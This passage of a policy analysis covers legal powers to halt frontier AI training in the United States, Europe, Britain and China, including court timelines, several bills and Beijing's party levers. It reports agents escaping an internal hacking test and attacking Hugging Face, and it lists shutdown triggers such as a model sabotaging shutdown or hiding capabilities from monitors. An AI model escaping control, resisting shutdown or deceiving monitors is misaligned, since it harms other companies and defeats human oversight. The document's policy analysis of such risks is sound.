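A halt may end before the lab wins its case. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the February 27 announcements, and her final ruling came exactly six months after them. The D.C. Circuit ruled more than six months after the March designation. If the test order had begun that winter, a judge as quick and skeptical as Lin would have ended it within a month, but under the D.C. Circuit's approach it would have lasted the full six months. An appeals court similarly let Truman keep the steel mills while his case went to the Supreme Court, so he held them for 55 days before he lost.

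The lab could not easily recover what it lost in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's financial losses as irreparable because the company could not recover them from the government even if it won.

Some labs might not sue, just as Anthropic left it to a customer to challenge the June export letter. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former judge, who observed that the "availability of potential authority" can be enough to get a company to agree.

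If one lab sued and won, others might follow. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited most injunctions to the parties in the case, although judges may still be able to cancel an agency's order for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. A lab that won an injunction for itself could resume training while its competitors could not, and even labs that had welcomed the halt would then have to consider suing.

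## Laws written to give a direct power to stop AI systems

A president who halted the labs would have a much better chance in court under a statute written for that purpose. No such American statute existed in early December 2026, though members of Congress had introduced several bills. The European Union had a narrower law in force, and British legislators were proposing one. These laws and bills differ mainly in which activity they would let a government stop.

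| Law or bill | Release | Inference | Training | Construction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU | For EU customers | No | No | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident | After an incident | Doubtful | No | House bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | For superintelligence | Yes | No | House bill |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No | No | No | Yes | Bills in both chambers |
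| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | No | No | No | Senate bill |
| British emergency powers | In an emergency | In an emergency | By closing the data center | No | Proposed amendment |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped during an internal test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days after the disclosure, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors were Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas.

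The draft bill on Lieu's website is date-stamped July 13, so the sponsors were already working on it before the escape was disclosed. The escape may still explain the bill's timing, and The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it the trigger. The sponsors also cited the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, for which they thought Commerce had used export law "awkwardly."

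The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would cover companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 50 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If training uses 40 percent of the chips' capacity, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little below the test order's threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will pay for larger training runs, and more models will fall outside the bill's scope unless officials lower the figure. The bill requires the homeland security secretary to update the definitions every year.

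Covered companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The secretary could order them to do so after a "covered incident," which means one of the following:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
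- The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The developer or operator loses control, for example because the model pursues a goal they did not intend or gets unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the deaths-and-damage trigger requires any harm, although The Next Web calls the bill's criteria a high bar. A model that changed its own safety restrictions without permission would qualify even if no harm followed. However, the bill's text requires that an incident has already occurred, so an alarming test result would not be enough. That makes the power narrower than its sponsors suggest in their press release, which describes an authority over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, as quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

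The bill also exempts anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing," which could exempt the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking a test when they broke in. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could reply that the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI would still have a reasonable case.

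A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, which upheld Anthropic's supply chain label, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no time limit on the order itself. Meanwhile, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and officials would verify the shutdown through audits, remote data or inspections.

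The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Officials could impose either fine only after giving the lab notice and a chance for a hearing. Disobeying an emergency order for six months could cost a lab about $3.7 billion. By comparison, the chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost about $82 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so a rich lab in the middle of an important training run might consider paying the fine. The attorney general could also sue, and defying a court order would be riskier for a lab than owing a fine.

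**Would it stop a training run?** The listed actions all concern a system that already exists. An order to stop inference would interrupt reinforcement learning on that system, but the company could go on pre-training its successor. The secretary may also order anything else "proportionate" to the incident, so after an escape the secretary might tell the company to stop training the next model too. A judge might well rule that the word "proportionate" does not grant so large a power. The secretary also could not give that order to the company's competitors unless they had incidents of their own, so the bill could not support the test order.

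The bill would probably cover a model that no outsider can use if the developer is a company like OpenAI. The bill's definition of covered technology depends on the cost of computing and does not mention release, so a company that qualifies through its public products would seem to be covered for its secret models as well. The company's lawyers could argue that the bill refers to a company offering and earning money from "such technology," and that an unreleased model earns nothing. A well-funded lab with no products would not be covered. Even with a covered company, officials would depend heavily on the company's own incident report, which is due 15 days after it learns of the incident.

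Lieu has promised a stricter bill on models before deployment. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would forbid companies to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. The ban would not apply to a lab that trained such a model but never deployed it.

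### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill on September 23 that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of "advanced" AI. Advanced systems are those trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

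The pause would be stricter than the test order. Its threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover even a model the size of GPT-4. About 1,600 H100s can complete a training run of that size in six months, so many companies not usually considered frontier labs could do one. Because the pause applies to development, a lab could not avoid it by keeping the model in-house.

After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Many current models can deceive people at least some of the time, so the effect of that clause would depend heavily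 on how the department interpreted it.

The definition of superintelligence raises a similar problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan defines it more narrowly, as a system that beats humans in most domains. The difference matters because, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day GPT-6 Astra came out that it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If Brockman is right, the summary's wording could permanently ban a product already on sale, and the new department would supervise its destruction.

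Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty," which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. These penalties would frighten executives far more than the Defense Production Act's one-year sentence.

The bill's weak point is detecting violations. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that labs would have to give the department complete access to their data centers and digital systems. But the pause would begin on the day the bill became law, when the department would have no staff to use that access. Prosecutors could bring cases from the first day, but only over training runs they had heard about. The pause would be due to end by the time the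 department had enough inspectors to check on it. A president who disliked the law could also prolong the pause by never filling the jobs, or end it within weeks by declaring the department ready.

The bill has support from some of the people it would restrict. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. Employees like these could be a valuable source of information about secret runs, at least until inspectors are in place.

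### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

In March, Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a bill to stop construction of AI data centers. Labs could still develop models with every chip they already had, although *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, presents the bill as a reasonable pause in AI development.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress) would forbid companies to start or continue building AI data centers, or to upgrade existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," as well as sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Counting servers and cooling, an H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them. Together they would take nearly seven months to complete 10^26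 operations. The 20-megawatt threshold is therefore close to the power needed by the smallest cluster that could do a frontier training run in a reasonable time.

The bill does not define "upgrading." If the word includes replacing old chips with new ones, the moratorium would freeze the labs' computing power at roughly its current level, which would start to constrain them within a year or two. If it does not, the labs could keep increasing their computing power by installing newer chips in their existing buildings.

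The moratorium would last until Congress passed further laws and one of them expressly ended it. Those laws would have to provide for federal review of AI products before release. They would also have to prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth with the public, protect consumers from higher electricity bills and give local communities a veto over new sites. A government that wanted a temporary halt for safety reasons could be unable to lift it because of a dispute about wages.

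The bill's enforcement powers are surprisingly weak. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and withhold future permits, but the bill includes no fines or prison terms. Construction is hard to hide, though, so illegal construction would be easier to detect than illegal training.

### Europe's recall power and Britain's emergency amendment

Of these direct powers, only the European Union's is already law. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026, and the rules apply to American labs that sell in Europe.

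The article uses the word "request," but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats it as a power to require action. Companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues and may use its formal powers if these are not enough. The article also allows officials to hold another dialogue before requesting a measure, but does not require them to. A recall within 72 hours therefore seems legally possible but unlikely.

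A recall would halt a model's release only in the European market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so even a European lab could continue training. An American lab could also leave Europe and keep its model and its training run. It would lose many customers by leaving, which gives the Commission real bargaining power, but the Commission could not promise China that training had stopped.

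In Britain, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would let a minister shut down data centers, or AI systems in them, during an emergency. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could cancel the measures or award compensation. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed the amendment, and eleven members from several parties backed it.

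The amendment also covers the practical means of shutting systems down, which the American bills mostly omit. Data centers that train or run AI would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. If an operator failed to comply, officials could themselves close the premises or turn off the systems.

The minister could stop training in a data center by shutting it down, but only if an AI system had already helped compromise important networks and created a catastrophic risk. The system must also be one that many people in Britain or providers of essential services can use, so an escape by a secret model might not count. Britain could not use the amendment to carry out the test order, because a training run that had caused no harm would not meet these conditions.

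The amendment is not law. The Commons had not considered it by June 3, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. According to TechRound, the government had not approved the idea. Even if the amendment passed, Britain would control only the computers within its borders. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supports the power but argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Britain relies too heavily on foreign technology companies.

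### Abuse, outages and the race with China

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to shut down AI systems to an administration that had spent much of the year fighting Anthropic. Critics worry that officials could use a shutdown as a political weapon. The sponsors argue that government needs what Lieu calls "clear authority and process." They have a point. Commerce switched off Anthropic's models in June without publicly explaining why, whereas the bill requires an incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress. But the secretary would both decide whether an incident had happened and hear the first appeal. The clause about hidden intentions is especially open to abuse, because a company would find it very hard to prove that its model had none.

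A shutdown could also harm hospitals, banks and power companies that use the model every day, including some abroad. According to The Next Web, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in July to play down foreign fears of an American kill switch, and the bill came a day after Reuters reported this. Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses the concern by requiring the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. It also suggests slowing a model down or moving customers to an earlier version. These alternatives would work only if customers had prepared for them, and moving to an earlier version would not help if it had the same flaw.

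Bill Gates objects that the discussion is premature. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" in a way that prevents people from shutting them down. Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. The July attack weakens his argument, because OpenAI's agents did get into another company's computers, though OpenAI could still stop them. Monitoring and shutdown also depend on each other, because officials cannot order a response to an incident they never hear about.

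The objection that a halt could help China applies most strongly to the bills that would stop training or construction. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence "wins," and that America would keep its lead. Critics in both parties said the construction moratorium could give China an advantage, according to Fine Day Radio's *Progressive Lawmakers Propose Halt to New AI Data Centers Nationwide*.

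Casar's answer is to combine a ban with international agreements, as the United States did during the Cold War. The superintelligence bill would direct the State Department to seek those agreements. But the American pause would begin immediately, even without China's agreement, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause on those terms. The moratorium bill takes a more forceful approach by banning exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. The export ban would put pressure on China, but also on allies such as Japan and Britain, and it would not affect chips that China makes for itself.

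The two answers might satisfy someone who thinks American restraint would make an agreement easier to reach, but not someone who thinks a few months' lead decides everything. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wants an enforceable deal with China and supports the AI Kill Switch Act, but he did not endorse the superintelligence ban and called for a "more measured approach."

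### After the November elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate from January 2027. The bills now before Congress will expire when this Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The party has not agreed on how far to go. Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda on the first day. Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, has accused Republicans of failing to restrain the industry, but his own bill is much milder. Wilkins thinks moderate Democrats may not support the ban. The House version of the construction moratorium had only nine cosponsors, according to congressional records.

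Even a united party would need votes from the other party, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Before the election, Trump also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Bipartisan bills have had trouble too. In September the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, a bill by the Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana that would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems.

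The AI Kill Switch Act probably has the best chance of becoming law, since it has a Republican sponsor and leaves companies alone until something goes wrong. Because it applies only then, a president could not use it to keep a promise to stop training nationwide. The superintelligence bill would allow this, but its leading supporters are progressives, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

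## The legal and party powers Beijing holds over its AI firms

China doesn't have a law that expressly lets the government stop a training run either. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Chinese leaders need such a law less than an American president does, because they can also direct a company through party and state channels, whether or not a statute authorizes it, and the company has little hope of getting a judge to intervene.

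### Which laws reach training

The main rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC could therefore halt the release of new models in China by refusing to register them. Regulators also suspend a service if the company seriously violates the rules or refuses to correct a problem (PwC, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

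The Measures give Beijing much less power over training. A draft from April 2023 covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the public, but PwC points out that the final version dropped "develops." The Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that build generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a lab that keeps its model secret has nothing to register. A company that does offer a public service must train its models on lawfully obtained data, but the Measures don't limit the size of its training runs.

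Newer rules on research ethics may apply more directly to training. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethical review of AI science and technology, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. But China's ethics rules rely mainly on institutions to review their own work, so to stop training, a lab's ethics committee would have to reject its employer's most important project.

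The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone who operates a network, which should include a lab's training cluster. Regulators can make an operator suspend business if it neglects its security duties. Amendments in force since January 1, 2026 increased the fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). They also added an article on AI, but it mostly promises state support for research and creates no detailed duties. Officials could close a cluster under this law only if they found a security failure at that lab.

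The Data Security Law of 2021 is a better fit for a training halt. Training a model means processing enormous amounts of data, and the law lets the state review any data processing that may affect national security. The result is final. The law doesn't mention models or computing power, so officials would have to interpret it broadly, much as American lawyers would have to do with the Defense Production Act. The even broader National Security Law of 2015 provides for security reviews of key technologies and of any activity that may affect national security, and it requires companies to cooperate with the security agencies.

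China's national emergency response plan, which the party and the cabinet reissued in February 2025, lists AI among the risks officials should prepare for. The plan assigns responsibilities but doesn't create a power to close a lab. Under the Emergency Response Law, officials can shut down equipment and suspend production after an accident if continuing could spread the harm. They might use that law after a model escaped, but it would be an awkward basis for stopping a training run that had not hurt anyone.

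### Where the state owns shares

A golden share is a small state stake, often about 1 percent, with special rights such as a board seat or a veto. In the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, state bodies acquired seats on some companies' boards, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy. In 2021, an investor linked to the CAC took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. ByteDance makes the Doubao models, so Beijing could send a stop order to at least one frontier lab through a director it had chosen. The director could put the order to the board and report whether the company obeyed, although contacting the founder directly would be faster.

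The state has much less formal power at the younger labs. WireScreen, a company that analyzes Chinese corporate records, traced their shareholders to the ultimate owners as of August 6, 2026, in its report *Built and Owned* (2026).

| Company | Founder's position | State's position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% of the Chinese company | 0.28%, held by a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | 51.8% of the Chinese company | 18.1%, spread across 18 government bodies |
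| MiniMax | Under a quarter of the shares, but control through weighted votes | No stake shown |

The state fund's stake in DeepSeek is tiny, but it is reportedly the only outside stake with a vote, because the commercial investors in the June 2026 funding round accepted non-voting units. The fund still can't outvote the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and WireScreen doesn't report that the stake carries a veto or a board seat, so it is hard to call the stake a golden share on the public evidence.

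None of Moonshot's 13 direct shareholders is a government body, but state bodies have invested in the funds and partnerships behind them. The national pension fund has 7.4 percent, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 percent, and the city government of Yangzhou 1 percent. These bodies would have trouble stopping a training run as shareholders, because an investor in a fund does not usually vote the fund's shares and the founder, Yang Zhilin, holds a majority anyway.

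Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent. Beijing could pressure Alibaba, but MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had 72.1 percent of the votes when the company listed in Hong Kong in January. MiniMax's holding company is outside mainland China, but that would offer little protection, because officials could order the operating company in Shanghai to halt.

The founders' control probably makes a halt easier. If officials can persuade or frighten Liang, Yang and Yan, hardly anyone else at their companies could overrule them. A lab with dispersed owners and an independent board would take longer to comply.

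### Party committees, summonses and passports

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization in any workplace with at least three party members. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before management makes them. In a private company, its formal role is smaller, mainly promoting party policy and seeing that the company obeys the law. The committee's secretary could pass a stop order on to staff, but has no formal power to run the computers. Party members on staff might be more useful as informants, since an engineer among them could tell officials about a run that had secretly continued.

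Party discipline would apply to few of the industry's leaders. WireScreen cites a February 2025 list of 52 people who lead Chinese AI, of whom seven were party members. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

A summoned meeting, or *yuetan*, would be much faster. Regulators call in a company's executives, describe a problem and tell them what to change. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law provide for such meetings when officials see a serious security risk, and officials don't have to publish what they say in them. They could summon the heads of all the main labs on the same day. An executive who ignored them could expect fines, inspections or worse, as regulators showed in their campaigns against Ant and Didi.

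Beijing also controls whether AI researchers can leave the country. The first publicly reported case was at DeepSeek, where staff began handing in their passports after the R1 model made the company famous in early 2025. In May 2026 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, reported that more companies were asking senior researchers for their passports, on the grounds that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. The requests amounted to an exit ban that no judge had reviewed. Some researchers heard that this was company policy, and others that it was government guidance.

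Holding researchers' passports keeps them from joining a foreign lab during a halt and gives officials leverage over them, but it doesn't stop AI chips from running. The Next Web cautions that the controls will become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand people.

Officials have more specific ways to pressure founders. They have warned top AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly because they feared American authorities would detain them as bargaining chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, another frontier lab, were reportedly preparing to list their shares in August 2026, and Chinese regulators can delay or block a listing. A founder who defied a stop order could therefore lose the freedom to travel and the chance to raise billions.

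### Manus and foreign money

Beijing has used its powers over an AI firm that had moved abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, developed its product in China and moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Rong (2026) recounts what followed in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine *South Wind Window*. Several ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026, the state planning agency's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investments prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again.

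Beijing thus undid an American company's purchase of a Singapore-based business. It also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Moving a company's headquarters is not enough to escape Chinese control. But about four months passed between the order and the announcement, far longer than the test order's 72 hours. Undoing a merger is more complicated than stopping a training run, so the delay doesn't prove that a halt would be slow. Beijing also did not tell Manus to stop developing its agents.

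An instruction about funding is a closer precedent. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, and several other agencies told leading AI companies to refuse American capital unless they had clearance. The companies included Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, The Next Web reported. A halt would also require officials to tell several competing labs at once to give up something valuable.

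The pressure on companies to keep their ownership in China should make later orders easier to enforce. StepFun dismantled its offshore holding structure in April, and Moonshot was reportedly considering doing the same. New State Council rules on overseas investment took effect on July 1. Rong describes them as a way to control where AI companies move their people and shares.

### The 2026 export rules

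In June and early July 2026, the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Three people familiar with the talks described them to Reuters in a report carried by The Straits Times. One said officials had discussed making leaks of AI technology an offense under national security law. Officials also asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

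The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on October 16 was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of exports that are prohibited or need a license. A model's core technology would need a license if the model used at least 10^26 computing operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Rong identifies Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above the parameter limit.

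Chinese officials have chosen the same computing threshold that the test order uses, which suggests they at least expect Chinese developers to reach it. But like American export controls, the new rules would apply to transfers, not to domestic training.

Beijing took the opposite position on remote access from the one Washington took against Anthropic in June. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by Xie and Huang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson says the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers counts as an export, but answering that customer's questions over the internet doesn't. The draft also excludes technology that is already public and promises almost automatic licenses for new open-source releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports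 amid US rivalry* (2026) says this could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches the transfers more closely.

The public had until November 15 to comment on the list, but its registration requirement took effect at once, so Beijing can evidently impose a new duty on the whole industry in a day. The Commerce Ministry's announcement (2026) required companies to register before they transferred ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensed it for use there, or came under foreign control. Exports already in progress also had to be registered, and the ministry can add other situations by notice.

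DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within about a week. Some headlines, including AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), called this state approval, but the announcement requires only registration. MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), so the ministry learns about some models before their release. But the main details it collects are the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. A company that doesn't plan to export doesn't have to tell the ministry what it is training.

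### Do companies simply obey?

Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that companies and local governments have real influence over Chinese AI policy, though they see some truth in Western accounts, which often describe a chain of command from Xi Jinping to the companies. They examined corporate constitutions, government contracts and policy documents, with case studies of companies such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. The state usually held minority stakes and used board seats or preferred shares to influence strategy, while founders ran the business. Local governments relied more on subsidies than on orders, and companies helped shape the rules.

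The history of the 2023 Measures supports them. The April draft would have required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese scholars published proposed changes, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the text. Another Carnegie study (2024) found that academics, journalists and company researchers had also strongly influenced earlier AI rules. The difference between the summer's talks and October's draft may be another case of companies getting what they wanted, although officials had their own reasons to want Chinese models to sell abroad.

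This is good evidence about how Beijing writes rules, but weaker evidence about whether a company could refuse a direct order from top leaders. A company can bargain over a draft for months and still obey the final decision immediately. Cheng and Lim also say that public records don't capture every channel of state influence, and party instructions and private phone calls are the most likely to be missing. Their paper came out before the Manus order and the instruction on American capital. In both cases, the central government was far less collaborative than they describe.

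Local governments could make a halt harder to enforce. Cities have invested in labs, subsidized them and competed to attract them. A mayor whose city stands to lose tax revenue and a famous company has little reason to look hard for a hidden training run. Beijing would be relying on many such officials to check that labs were obeying its order.

### Carrying out the test order in Beijing

A decision this consequential would almost certainly come from Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the party. The CAC could then deliver it. It is the same organization as the office of the party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* lists as a principal drafter of that law. The CAC can therefore give a company a party instruction and a state order in the same meeting. The NDRC would probably attend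 too, since it handled Manus and the restrictions on American capital.

Officials would need to summon about ten companies. Five are the independent labs DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), and the others are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent. Their executives could receive the order on the first day and stop their known training runs well within 72 hours. A written notice citing the Data Security Law or the National Security Law might follow, or Beijing might never publish one.

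A court would almost certainly not block the test order. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, and sometimes win, but the Administrative Litigation Law bars suits over acts of state in defense and foreign affairs and over orders that apply generally. The test order applies to every developer, and if it followed an agreement with Washington, officials could also call it an act of state in foreign affairs. The law also bars suits over decisions that another statute makes final, such as a data security review. Companies can't use the law to sue party bodies, because the party is not an administrative agency. Even a company with a good legal argument would be asking judges to overrule the party leaders who control their careers.

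The Chinese statutes that could support a training halt are vague and none mentions training runs, but no judge is likely to rule against the government on those grounds. A foreign government that read only the text of Chinese law could therefore easily underestimate what Beijing can do.

**Secret training runs** would be harder to stop. The CAC's register covers public services, and the Commerce Ministry's register covers planned exports. Party members and worried employees might report a hidden run, but a founder could limit how many people knew about it. Some Chinese labs also train on chips in other countries, where Chinese inspectors have no powers.

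Keeping the halt in place for six months would depend more on politics than on law. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind or the economy is weak. If American labs kept training, the ministries responsible for growth would soon press to end the halt, and Chinese labs would have powerful allies in the city governments that fund them.

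The order would also have to cover military research. The party commands the People's Liberation Army directly, so Xi could order the army to stop without using any of these laws. But the CAC and the NDRC regulate civilian companies, so neither would be well placed to check whether the army had obeyed.

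## How China's past crackdowns worked out

In 2020 and 2021, Chinese officials stopped what would have been the largest share listing in history, removed the country's main ride-hailing app from app stores, closed most of the school-tutoring industry and banned bitcoin mining. These cases helped persuade people abroad that Beijing can stop any industry it chooses. The evidence supports that belief well for single companies but less well for whole industries.

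### Ant and Didi

Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, planned to raise at least $34 billion by listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. In late October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators summoned him and two executives on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Regulators then overhauled Ant's business, ending the process in July 2023 with a fine of about $1 billion. Alipay kept working throughout, but Ant still had not listed when the overhaul ended.

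Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York on June 30, 2021. The CAC, China's internet regulator, announced a security review on July 2 and on July 4 ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. People who already had the app could still order rides. The app stayed out of stores for about 18 months, during which Didi paid a fine of about $1.2 billion and left the New York exchange.

Both times, officials acted within the 72 hours the test order allows, counting from the first public step. They worked through a stock exchange and a few app stores, which the companies couldn't avoid, and anyone could check the result. The Didi order resembled a partial release halt, since it mostly cut off new customers. A training run happens inside the company, so officials would have to trust the company to stop it or send someone to verify that it had.

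### The tutoring ban

On July 24, 2021, the Communist Party and the cabinet published rules that barred companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education. Existing companies had to become nonprofits. The two largest, New Oriental and TAL, stopped teaching those subjects to those children by the end of the year. The education ministry counted about 124,000 tutoring centers before the ban and fewer than 10,000 by the end of February 2022.

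The Carnegie Endowment cites tutoring as an example of Beijing's willingness to wreck an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. It adds that such losses seemed affordable because the economy grew 8.4 percent in 2021.

The ministry had counted businesses, but lessons continued without them. Tutors taught in apartments and over video calls, and some families hired them as live-in "nannies." Children still faced the same entrance exams, so parents kept buying lessons, often at higher prices. In 2023 the ministry issued national penalties for illegal tutoring, which suggests the ban had not ended the practice. By 2024 New Oriental was opening learning centers again.

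China took about five months to close the tutoring companies, but tutoring itself was almost impossible to stamp out because a tutor needs only a student and a table. Training a frontier AI model is far harder to do at home, so bitcoin mining is a better comparison.

### Bitcoin mining before and after the ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that race to solve mathematical puzzles, and the winner of each race earns new bitcoins. The combined speed of all these computers is called the hash rate, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), or billions of billions of guesses a second. Before the ban, many Chinese miners ran warehouses full of machines near cheap coal or hydropower, and these warehouses looked a lot like today's AI data centers.

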